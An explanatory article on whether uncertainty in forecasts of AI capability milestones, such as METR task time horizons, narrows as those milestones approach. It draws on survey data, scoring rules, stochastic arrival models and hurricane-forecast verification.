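# Does uncertainty about AI capability milestones shrink as they approach?

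## What would it mean for uncertainty about an AI milestone to shrink?

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Forecasters usually state their predictions as probabilities, or as a range around a best guess, so that others can check them later. They include AI researchers, traders on prediction markets, and superforecasters, who are generalists who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments. People who must prepare for a new AI capability before it exists want to know whether forecasts improve as it gets closer.

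In April and May 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered two questions about AI ability in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey. Both questions were about the length of software task, in human working time, that the best AI model completes with an 80% chance of success. The first was how long that would be by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The second was when the length would first reach 8 hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

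The end-of-2026 question is a fixed-date question. The date is set and the quantity is uncertain, so shrinking uncertainty means a narrower range of hours. The 8-hour question is an arrival-date question, where shrinking uncertainty means a narrower range of years because the quantity is set and the date is uncertain.

Agreement on one kind of question says surprisingly little about the other. The three groups sat within half an hour of each other on the fixed date and nine years apart on the arrival. Some arithmetic shows how odd that is. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that a close relative of this measure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, or roughly nine months at that pace, which lands in the autumn of 2027. To get to 2030 instead, the doubling time has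 to stretch to somewhere between 29 and 39 months. The public's two medians imply more than seven years per doubling. (Medians from two separate questions need not describe any one person's view, so this is a rough check and no more.)

### How far away is the event?

Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date or event it concerns. A panelist who answered the end-of-year question on 11 May 2026 knew that the lead time was 234 days and would shrink by one day each day.

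For an arrival-date question, by contrast, nobody knows a forecast's lead time until the event has happened. The same panelist's other answer would have a lead time of six months if the event came in November 2026, and more than ten years if it came in 2037. Someone living through the approach therefore cannot reason that forecasts ought to be good by now because the event is two years off, since they don't know whether it is.

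Researchers can only sort old forecasts by their distance from a milestone once that milestone has arrived. The sample therefore excludes milestones that forecasters expected within five years and are still waiting for.

### What counts as a milestone

Many AI milestones are scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Most benchmarks have a maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Once the record is 98%, anyone can correctly predict that next year's record will be between 98% and 100%. The range of predictions has narrowed because the score can't exceed 100%, without anyone learning more about AI.

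METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built the measure in the LEAP questions partly to get a more interpretable scale. Its task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time *t*:

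p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·ln t))

The constants *a* and *b* are chosen to best fit that model's record. The 50% task time horizon is the *t* at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the *t* at which it crosses 80%. Neither is the length of time a model can work unattended, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR suggests interpreting a 2-hour horizon in terms of what a new hire or a freelancer with little context can do in two hours, rather than what an experienced employee can do.

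Measurements of AI time horizons are noisy enough to matter for forecasting. Version 1.1 of METR's task suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 are 8 hours or longer, and only five of those 31 have measured human times (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time was robust to within 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, an error of that size shifts an arrival date by about eight months.

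More long tasks help, but only to a limited extent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), reporting on that update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the leading models at tasks that take people about a working week, and notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates.

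Present-state uncertainty, or doubt about what AI systems can do now, sets a minimum width for an honest forecast, even when the lead time reaches zero. The choice of tasks adds to this uncertainty. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% figure of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, which was extrapolated from benchmark scores and never measured, with figures of roughly 9 to 12 minutes that Naam derives from work inside Google and OpenAI. Two forecasters thinking of these different kinds of task could disagree by years about when a milestone will arrive, even if they agree completely about AI progress.

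Other milestones, such as capability thresholds, have no scale. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which someone has decided in advance that something must change, typically a company that has promised stronger safeguards. In a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tried to answer a related question, whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate AI research at its developer, Anthropic. METR kept this separate from checking any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question again with access to internal data, and still found that much of the evidence supported more than one reading. Forecasting when a model will reach such a threshold involves uncertainty about both the date and what would count as reaching it.

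### Narrower, closer, better calibrated

A forecast's width is the distance between two of its stated percentiles. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% task time horizon of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile around 15 and the 80th around 40, so the 20th-to-80th width was about 25 hours.

Someone who expects the uncertainty to shrink might mean that forecasters' ranges will narrow, so that the same forecaster asked again in September would give a range narrower than 25 hours. They might also mean that the error will fall, with the median landing closer to the result, or that calibration will improve. A forecaster is well calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that things given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. People often confuse these three claims, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

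Suppose a forecaster starts the year with Cotra's numbers, revises in June to a median of 21 hours and a range of 18 to 24, and the actual figure at year's end is 40. The revision narrowed the range from 25 hours to 6 but increased the median's error from 16 hours to 19. The June forecast is worse even though it has more sharpness, the term for how concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it proves right.

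Calibration needs more than one question to show itself. A 20th-to-80th range should miss four times in ten, so a single miss proves little. Take twenty questions instead. One forecaster gives ranges whose top is four times their bottom, and twelve of the twenty results fall inside. That is 60%, as it should be: wide and calibrated. Another gives ranges of plus or minus 10% and catches four of the twenty, which is narrow and wrong. If the second forecaster learns from this and stretches the ranges until they catch twelve, calibration has improved *because* the stated uncertainty grew. (Twenty questions about the same year can also all go wrong together from one surprise, which is why serious tests use many forecasts made at many times.)

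### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule combines sharpness and calibration into one number. The simplest is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) over all questions, so a lower score is better.

In February 2026, traders on Manifold's prediction market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 95% chance that the year's longest 50% task time horizon would exceed 8 hours, 53% that it would exceed 20 hours, and 14% that it would exceed 40 hours. If the result were 25 hours, the squared differences would be (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, (0.53 − 1)² = 0.2209 and (0.14 − 0)² = 0.0196, for an average score of 0.081. Answering 50% to all three questions would score 0.25.

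The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If the real chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest, and therefore best, when p = q. Proper rules are also useful for more than forecasts of the future. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a set of them to show that their re-estimated task time horizons performed better than METR's in cross-validation.

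The log score is also proper, and much harsher on confident mistakes. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln p

When an event happens, the forecaster's penalty is 0.11 if they gave it a 90% probability, 2.3 if they gave it 10%, 4.6 if they gave it 1%, and infinite if they gave it zero. For a forecast of a continuous quantity, the probability density at the result replaces the probability *p*.

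Both rules need some adapting before they suit a forecast like Cotra's, which spreads belief over a whole range of hours. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to that case. Take every possible threshold *x*, compute the squared difference between the forecast chance that the result is at or below *x* and what turned out to be true (0 or 1), and add it all up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

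Here *F(x)* is the forecast probability of a result no greater than *x*, *y* is the actual result, and the bracket equals 1 when *y* is at or below *x* and 0 otherwise. The score is in the units of the question, in this case hours. If a forecaster names a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the actual result. The Manifold market had eighteen thresholds, enough to approximate the CRPS for its traders and compare it with that of a prediction of exactly 20 hours.

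| Result at the end of the year | CRPS of the traders' distribution | CRPS of "exactly 20 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 2.5 | 0 |
| 25 hours | 3.6 | 5 |
| 40 hours | 11.7 | 20 |

The flat prediction does better only if the result lands between about 17 and 23 hours. A wider prediction does slightly worse when the best guess is good and much better when it isn't.

Judging a forecaster's skill requires comparing the forecast's score with that of a simple baseline, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". In January, Cotra estimated that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but forecast 24 because progress might have sped up. Comparing the scores of these two forecasts would test whether Cotra's adjustment improved on the trend.

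Baselines matter especially for the question of lead time, because they also improve as the date nears. When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest measured 80% task time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That brought the baseline forecast of "no change" to within half an hour of the expert median, with more than seven months of the year left. A record can only rise (corrections aside), so the error of "no change" can never grow as the date approaches. A forecaster's error may therefore fall over the year just because the forecaster keeps up with METR's published results. A better sign of skill is beating the baseline at the same lead time.

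### Years, and years in proportion

The width of a range also depends on the units used to measure it. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is ten times as wide in hours as a range of 1.5 to 4 hours, but both cover the same ratio, about 1.4 doublings. That much progress takes about ten months at seven months per doubling, or five months at the 3.6 months per doubling that Faisal reports for recent models. For a quantity that grows by doubling, the ratio is usually the fairer measure.

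Forecasters can measure uncertainty about an arrival date by its absolute width, in years, or by its relative width, which is those years divided by the time they think is left. LEAP's experts also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals across non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Forecasting Research puts the median expert's date at 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, assuming that most panelists agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The absolute width, measured between the quartiles, is 26 years. The median was 24 years away, so the relative width was about 1.1.

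Suppose that in 2046 the same panel still puts the median at 2050, with quartiles at 2048 and 2053. The absolute width has fallen to 5 years, but the relative width is 5 divided by the 4 years left until the median, or 1.25, which is slightly larger than before. The absolute width matters more for scheduling a safety test or a law, while the relative width is the better measure of whether forecasters have learned anything about the pace of the remaining work.

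The absolute width of a forecast range can shrink while its width relative to the best guess stays the same. A forecaster who always says "between half and twice my best guess" gives a range of 10 to 40 years when the best guess is 20 years away, and 1 to 4 years when it is 2 years away. The range has narrowed from 30 years to 3 only because the best guess has drawn nearer. If the best guess stays 20 years away as the milestone approaches, the range stays 30 years wide, even in the month before the milestone arrives.

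## Does probability theory say that uncertainty must shrink?

Uncertainty must shrink on average if the question stays the same and the forecaster is a Bayesian, meaning someone who revises beliefs as probability theory prescribes. Such a forecaster cannot expect to be less certain after learning something than before. But that average covers everything they might learn, including that the milestone has arrived. While they are still waiting, their uncertainty can stay the same or even grow.

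### What new information does on average

The theory usually measures uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. (Its square root, the standard deviation, is in ordinary units such as years.) Write *T* for the date of a milestone and *X* for whatever the forecaster learns next. The law of total variance splits today's variance into two parts:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | X)] + Var(E[T | X])

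The first part is the variance that will remain after the news arrives, averaged over all the news that might come. The second is the variance of the revised best guess, which measures how far the news is likely to move it. Since a variance can't be negative, the remaining uncertainty can't on average exceed today's. The further the news is likely to move the best guess, the more uncertainty it removes on average.

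Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI model will pass a test by the end of the year, and a developer is about to publish an early result. The result has a 0.4 chance of being good, which would raise the forecaster's belief to 60%, and a 0.6 chance of being bad, which would lower it to 10%. Weighted by those chances, the two revised beliefs average 30%. If they averaged anything else, the forecaster should already have changed the forecast.

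For a yes-or-no question, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at the start. It falls to 0.09 after a bad result but rises to 0.24 after a good one. The expected variance after the result is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.15, which is 0.06 lower than at the start. Even without making a mistake, though, this forecaster has a 40% chance of ending up less certain than before.

The expected squared movement of the belief is also 0.06, from 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2². That is no coincidence. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proved that the two quantities are equal for a Bayesian, whatever the source of the information. The proof is short. If a belief moves from *p* to *q*, the squared movement minus the fall in variance is

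(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

and the right-hand side averages to zero because a Bayesian's expected *q* is *p*. Once the answer to a question is known, its variance is zero, so the squared movements over the question's whole life must on average add up to the variance at the start. Here that is 0.21, of which the developer's result accounts for 0.06.

This lets outsiders check forecasters without knowing what information the forecasters had. Someone who keeps making big revisions without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, as the geopolitical forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data tended to do.

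The identity also holds for a best guess about a date, if that guess is the mean. A forecaster whose standard deviation is 8 years has a variance of 64, so the squared revisions between now and the milestone should add up to about 64. Sixteen revisions of two years each would give that total, and so would a single revision of eight years. Repeatedly moving an AI forecast by a couple of years is therefore compatible with good reasoning. Forecasters who publish only a best guess are much harder to judge. Augenblick and Rabin proved that without some information about the spread, any sequence of best guesses, however erratic, could be the likely result of correct updating.

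### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers variance, but not the percentile ranges that most forecasters publish. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 85% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 15% chance of arriving in 2040. The 20th and 80th percentiles are both 2030, so the range between them has zero width. The forecaster then gets news that is equally likely to rule out 2040 or to double its probability to 30%. If the probability doubles, the 80th percentile moves to 2040 and the width becomes ten years. The expected width therefore rises from zero to five years, even though the expected variance falls.

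These averages also don't protect a forecaster whose picture of the world is wrong, because they are calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities. Someone who reasons perfectly from false premises can grow steadily more certain of the wrong date, and the changes in their forecast can still look consistent with how much their uncertainty has fallen.

The question must also stay the same. "What is the longest task that AI can do today?" has a new answer every few months, and uncertainty about the latest answer can grow without contradicting probability theory. Uncertainty about METR's task time horizon has grown in this way. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models mastered the task suite. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. By May, METR was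 warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

### Five models of arrival

For an arrival-date question, "it hasn't happened yet" is itself information, and its effect depends on what the milestone is waiting for.

#### Constant hazard

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is constant at λ = 0.2 per year. The chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λt), and the mean and standard deviation of the wait are both 1/λ, or 5 years. The 10th-to-90th percentile range runs from about six months to eleven and a half years. If the milestone has not arrived three years later, the range for the remaining wait is the same, and it stays the same until the milestone arrives.

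This is consistent with the law that expected variance can't rise. After one year, there is an 18% chance that the event has happened and no uncertainty remains, and an 82% chance that it hasn't and the variance is still 25. Expected variance therefore falls to about 20.5, but only because the event might have happened by then.

Uncertainty about whether a milestone will arrive by a deadline can grow as the deadline approaches. Suppose a milestone has an even chance of arriving each week, and the deadline is three weeks away. Augenblick and Rabin work through the same numbers for a politician trying to reach election day without a gaffe. The chance of making the deadline starts at 7/8, then drops to 3/4 after one week without the milestone and 1/2 after two. The variance rises from 0.11 to 0.19 to 0.25, then falls to zero when the third week settles the question.

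A constant hazard rate suits a milestone that depends on a single idea and shows no sign of getting closer, but most AI milestones that people forecast do show such signs.

#### Noisy progress towards a known threshold

Suppose instead that AI moves towards a known mark at a steady average speed, with random ups and downs. Let *d* be the distance left, *m* the average progress per year and *s* the noise, meaning the standard deviation of one year's progress. The time to reach the mark has

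mean = d/m and variance = d s²/m³

Physicists know this as the problem of when a drifting particle first reaches a given point. *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a cosmology paper, gives an equivalent formula and traces the distribution to Schrödinger in 1915. A rough derivation starts with the journey time, which is about d/m years. Over that time, the noise builds up to s√(d/m) units of progress. Dividing this by the speed *m* converts it to years, and squaring the result gives the variance.

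If a typical year brings two doublings of the task time horizon, give or take one, then a milestone ten doublings away has a mean wait of 60 months, with a standard deviation of 13 months. At two doublings away, the mean is 12 months and the standard deviation is 6. The distance has shrunk fivefold, but the standard deviation has only slightly more than halved, because it is proportional to the square root of the distance.

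For percentiles one needs the whole distribution, which Huang, in *STAT253/317 Lecture 25*, derives:

P(T < t) = Φ((mt − d)/(s√t)) + e^(2md/s²) Φ(−(mt + d)/(s√t))

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. With the same numbers, the 10th-to-90th percentile range is about 44 to 78 months with ten doublings left and 6 to 20 months with two left. The range narrows from 34 months to 14, but its ratio to the mean wait roughly doubles, from 0.56 to 1.17.

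The particle is only a rough model of AI progress. It can drift backwards, which a capability record can't. Capabilities also rise in jumps when developers release new models, so the last doubling or two before the milestone may come all at once.

#### Unknown speed

Random noise partly cancels out over a long forecast, but an error in the estimated rate of progress does not. If a milestone is *d* doublings away and each doubling takes an uncertain *τ* months, the wait is *d* × *τ* months, and the range for the wait is *d* times as wide as the range for *τ*. As the milestone approaches, the range for the wait narrows in proportion to *d*, so its width stays the same relative to the time left.

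Estimates of the speed of AI progress vary a lot. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days counting only models since 2023, and 89 days counting only those since 2024. The choice of tasks mattered too, since the previous version of the suite had given 165 days for the period since 2023. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by about August 2025. Progress did speed up that year, with a doubling time of around 135 days against 185 in 2024, but by far less than those arguments had suggested.

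If the speed is constant, forecasters will gradually learn it, and the width will then fall faster than the distance. But they will learn it slowly. Huang proves that once you know where a drifting particle started and where it is now, the path in between adds no information about its average speed. Testing AI every week therefore improves the estimate of the noise but not of the speed, which requires a longer record. After *t* years the standard error of the estimated speed is s/√t. With the numbers above, four years of data give 2 doublings a year plus or minus 0.5, or a doubling time of 4.8 to 8 months. And if the speed changes along the way, as METR's figures suggest, the old data are a poor guide to the speed over the remaining distance.

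#### Unknown threshold

The position of the threshold may also be uncertain. For example, someone may want to know when AI will be able to do a software engineer's job without knowing what test score corresponds to that. If the standard deviation of the threshold's position is *q* doublings, this adds q²/m² to the variance of the arrival date. This term doesn't depend on *d*, so getting closer doesn't reduce it. The standard deviation of the arrival date can't fall below q/m until somebody finds out where the threshold is, or AI crosses it and people notice.

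Questions about a published number avoid this problem. For example, everyone knows the exact threshold in "When will METR report an 80% horizon of 8 hours?", even if the measurement is noisy.

The distance to a milestone is also hard to measure. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly rises as the time humans need goes from about 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. A forecaster who counts doublings of task length assumes that future doublings will be about as hard as past ones.

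#### Heavy-tailed waits

The last model starts from the constant hazard and makes the hazard itself unknown. Suppose a forecaster thinks it averages 0.2 per year but could easily be far lower (formally, the forecaster's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/c, where c = 5 years). The chance of still waiting after *t* years is then

P(T > t) = c/(c + t)

The median wait is 5 years, and the 20th-to-80th percentile range is 1.25 to 20 years. Suppose five years pass without the milestone. The forecaster takes this as evidence that the hazard is low, and the formula for the remaining wait is the same with 10 in place of 5. The median remaining wait is now 10 years, and the range is 2.5 to 40. Each year without the milestone lengthens the median remaining wait and makes the date less certain.

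This result doesn't contradict the law of total variance, because the law doesn't apply to a wait whose variance is infinite from the start. The law still applies to yes-or-no versions of the question, such as whether the event will happen by 2040.

| Model | Standard deviation of the remaining wait | Width during the wait | Width relative to time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, λ | 1/λ | Stays the same | Stays the same |
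| Noisy progress to a known threshold | √(d s²/m³) | Falls with the square root of distance | Grows |
| Unknown speed | d × (standard deviation of 1/m) | Falls in proportion to distance | Stays the same |
| Unknown threshold | At least q/m | Falls to a floor | Grows |
| Heavy tail, after *u* quiet years | Infinite here; percentiles scale with c + u | Grows | Stays the same, as both grow |

A real milestone can involve several of these at once. If the errors are independent and not too large, the variances for noise, speed and threshold roughly add up:

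Var(T) ≈ d² Var(1/m) + d s²/m³ + q²/m²

Uncertainty about the speed of progress shrinks fastest, so it matters most when the milestone is far away. Uncertainty about the threshold matters more once the milestone is close.

### Ten doublings away, then two

METR's revised estimate for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, is a 50% task time horizon of 121 minutes. Ten doublings would take that to just over 2,000 hours, which *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, counts as a human working year. If each doubling takes between 4 and 7 months, the ten take between 40 and 70, which means arrival between August 2028 and February 2031. Once the horizon has reached about 500 hours, only two doublings remain, and the range is 8 to 14 months. The width has dropped from 30 months to 6 without anyone learning anything about the speed. (The range of 4 to 7 months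 is itself open to doubt. At the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024, ten doublings would take only 29 months.)

Now suppose the milestone is AI being able to do a project that would take a real employee a year, and that the corresponding horizon could be one doubling below or above 2,000 hours, at 1,000 or 4,000. In the worst case, the errors in speed and threshold add. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined half-width is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths.

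| Doublings left, by best guess | Only the speed is uncertain | Threshold uncertain too, worst case | Threshold uncertain too, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 to 70 months | 36 to 77 months | 39 to 71 months |
| 2 | 8 to 14 months | 4 to 21 months | 5 to 17 months |
| 0 | Now | 7 months ago to 7 months ahead | 5.5 months ago to 5.5 months ahead |

If the errors are independent, uncertainty about the threshold adds only about 2 months to the width when ten doublings remain. The two sources of error matter equally when between three and four doublings remain. With two left, uncertainty about the threshold increases the width from 6 months to between 12 and 13. When none remain, a forecaster who knows the current score perfectly can't tell whether the milestone is half a year away or was passed half a year ago.

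One doubling looks about right as a guess at the measurement error. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, and counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, or about half a doubling. But one doubling may be far too small for the gap between a test and real work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and a single order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months at the speeds above.

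Published ranges can leave out uncertainty about what the scores mean, which matters most for the nearest dates. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends the fitted trend to a working day, week, month and year, and gives a 5th-to-95th percentile range for each date. The ranges come from refitting the trend to 10,000 random resamplings of the models, so they reflect uncertainty about the trend but not about the meaning of the scores. The study notes that they also exclude uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

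### Telling the models apart

A list of arrival dates can't settle which model is right, so the evidence has to come from what happens before arrival. *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (Mazzolo, 2023) shows that quite different random processes can produce exactly the same distribution of arrival times as a particle with steady drift.

Precursor scores are one way to test whether the hazard is constant. Under a constant hazard, a benchmark score just below a milestone's threshold is no more informative about when the milestone will arrive than a score far below it. If milestones with high precursor scores reliably arrive sooner than those with low ones, progress is accumulating and the hazard is not constant.

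Researchers can separate noise from unknown speed by looking at how errors grow on fixed-date questions. They can extrapolate an old trend one year and four years ahead, many times over, and compare the errors in doublings. The four-year errors should be about twice as large as the one-year errors if random noise is the main problem, and about four times as large if the speed is wrong. *The Customer Is the Builder* includes a check of this general kind, which fits the trend only to models from before coding agents spread and compares its predictions with later measurements. One such split can't distinguish the two patterns, though, because a single change of pace would affect every later model.

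Doubt about the threshold should appear as disagreement between tests of the same AI. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimates shifted by about 0.6 and 1.2 doublings, though the models had not changed. If rival tests converge as AI approaches a milestone, the minimum uncertainty is falling. Better forecasts of the scores won't help much if the tests keep disagreeing by a doubling or more.

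We could test for heavy tails by measuring how late milestones arrive after missing their forecast dates. If progress is steady, a milestone that is already very late should usually be close to arriving, whereas if delays have a heavy tail, the later a milestone is, the longer it should still take. The test only works if it includes milestones that still have not arrived.

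## How do weather forecasters test whether forecasts improve as the date nears?

Weather forecasters keep all their forecasts, group them by lead time, and compare the errors at each lead time with those of a simple baseline. They have plenty of data because they forecast the same storm repeatedly as it approaches and learn the outcome within days.

### Error and skill at each lead time

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) predicts where each tropical cyclone will be over the next five days. After the season, it measures how far each predicted position was from the storm's actual path. It does the same for a baseline called CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses only how past storms moved (climatology) and how this storm is moving now (persistence). Skill is the percentage by which the official forecast improves on the baseline:

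skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these average errors for the Atlantic, in nautical miles (1.85 km each).

| Lead time | NHC error, 2020–24 | NHC error, 2025 | Baseline error, 2025 | Skill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 185.4 | 162.0 | 438.5 | 63% |
| 72 hours | 89.8 | 85.2 | 293.6 | 71% |
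| 48 hours | 58.7 | 53.4 | 190.6 | 72% |
| 24 hours | 34.3 | 32.6 | 89.2 | 63% |

In 2025 the average error of hurricane forecasts was four-fifths smaller one day ahead than five days ahead. The baseline's error shrank by the same proportion, so skill was 63% at both lead times. Skill peaked at 72% two days ahead and was only 52% at 12 hours, when assuming that the storm will carry on as it is already works quite well. Hurricane forecasts clearly get more accurate as the date nears, but a simple rule applied to the storm's latest position would achieve most of that improvement.

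A baseline also helps to show whether errors grew because forecasters got worse or because the year was harder to forecast. The NHC's five-day forecasts of wind speed missed by an average of 20.4 knots in 2025, 50% more than in the previous five years. Many storms strengthened very quickly that season, and the baseline's error rose by 90%, so the NHC's skill relative to the baseline rose from 32% to 46%. A sudden change in the pace of AI progress could likewise increase forecasters' errors even if they were no worse at forecasting.

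Average errors also depend on which cases are scored. The NHC scored 215 Atlantic track forecasts at 12 hours in 2025 but only 64 at five days, partly because it scores a forecast only if the storm is still a tropical cyclone at the predicted time. Short-lived storms therefore count only towards the short-range figures. When the NHC compares rival models, it uses only the occasions when all of them produced a forecast. In that comparison, Google DeepMind's model had a smaller error than the official forecast at three days (66.5 nautical miles against 81.4) but a slightly larger one at five days.

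Forecasts lose all skill at long enough lead times. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ensemble forecasts by running a weather model dozens of times from slightly different starting states and treating the spread of results as a probability distribution. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) looked for the lead time at which ECMWF's ensemble stopped scoring better than climatology on the CRPS. For the weather at a single place and moment, that lead time was 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and the region. Averages over wider areas and longer periods stayed predictable for longer.

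Measured skill depends on the baseline as well as the forecaster. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found that winter forecasts three to four weeks ahead had recently beaten persistence, the assumption that current weather will continue, by a large margin for the first time. But persistence had become easier to beat, apparently because recent winters had no long spells of unchanging weather. ECMWF accounts for this by also scoring forecasts from ERA5, an older system that it leaves unchanged, so that an easy year improves both sets of scores. A fixed trend rule, applied to AI in the same way every year, could serve the same purpose.

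### Murphy's split of the Brier score

A Brier score can improve because the forecaster knows more, because the stated probabilities have become more honest, or because the questions have become easier. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate these. Put all the forecasts that gave the same probability *pₖ* into one group, and call the number in the group *nₖ*. Find the share of each group that came true, *oₖ*, and the share of all *N* events that came true, *o*. Then

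Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite its name. The second term, resolution, measures how well the forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. It lowers the score, so higher resolution is better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events.

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes-or-no questions about AI, and the answer to 40 of them turns out to be yes. A year ahead, the forecaster gives 60 of the questions a 30% chance of yes, and 18 of those turn out yes. The other 40 get a 60% chance, and 22 turn out yes. A month ahead, the forecaster gives half the questions a 5% chance and the other half a 95% chance. Ten of the 50 questions given 5% turn out yes, as do 30 of the 50 given 95%.

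| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ahead | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.226 |
| A month ahead | 0.073 | 0.040 | 0.24 | 0.273 |
| A month ahead, with 20% and 60% in place of 5% and 95% | 0 | 0.040 | 0.24 | 0.200 |

The forecaster learned something during the year, since resolution more than doubled. The Brier score still got worse because the forecaster's confidence rose faster than their knowledge. Anyone looking only at the Brier scores would wrongly conclude that getting closer to the date hadn't helped.

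The uncertainty term can also mislead because it is small when events are rare. If only 5% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who says 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything about any particular event. Short-range AI questions often ask about unlikely events, such as whether a model will pass some hard test by next month, so their low Brier scores may be weak evidence that short-range forecasting is easier.

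The NHC estimates the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone, which is a rare example of forecasting whether something will arrive. It issued 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025, and it checks their reliability at two lead times. Cangialosi and colleagues found that over 2023 to 2025 the probabilities for the next 48 hours were well calibrated, while those for the next seven days were mostly too low.

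### Does the stated width match the error?

For forecasts of a quantity, meteorologists often begin with a rank histogram. With an ensemble of nine runs, they sort the results from lowest to highest, which gives ten slots where the actual result can fall: below all nine, between two neighbours, or above all nine. They then count how often each slot comes up over many forecasts. If the ensemble is well calibrated, the ten counts should be about equal. Usually, a U shape means the ranges are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

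The same method works for AI forecasts if forecasters state percentiles. If they give the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles, a fifth of the results should fall in each of the five ranges they define. With twenty results, each range would contain four on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so anything from two to six would be unremarkable.

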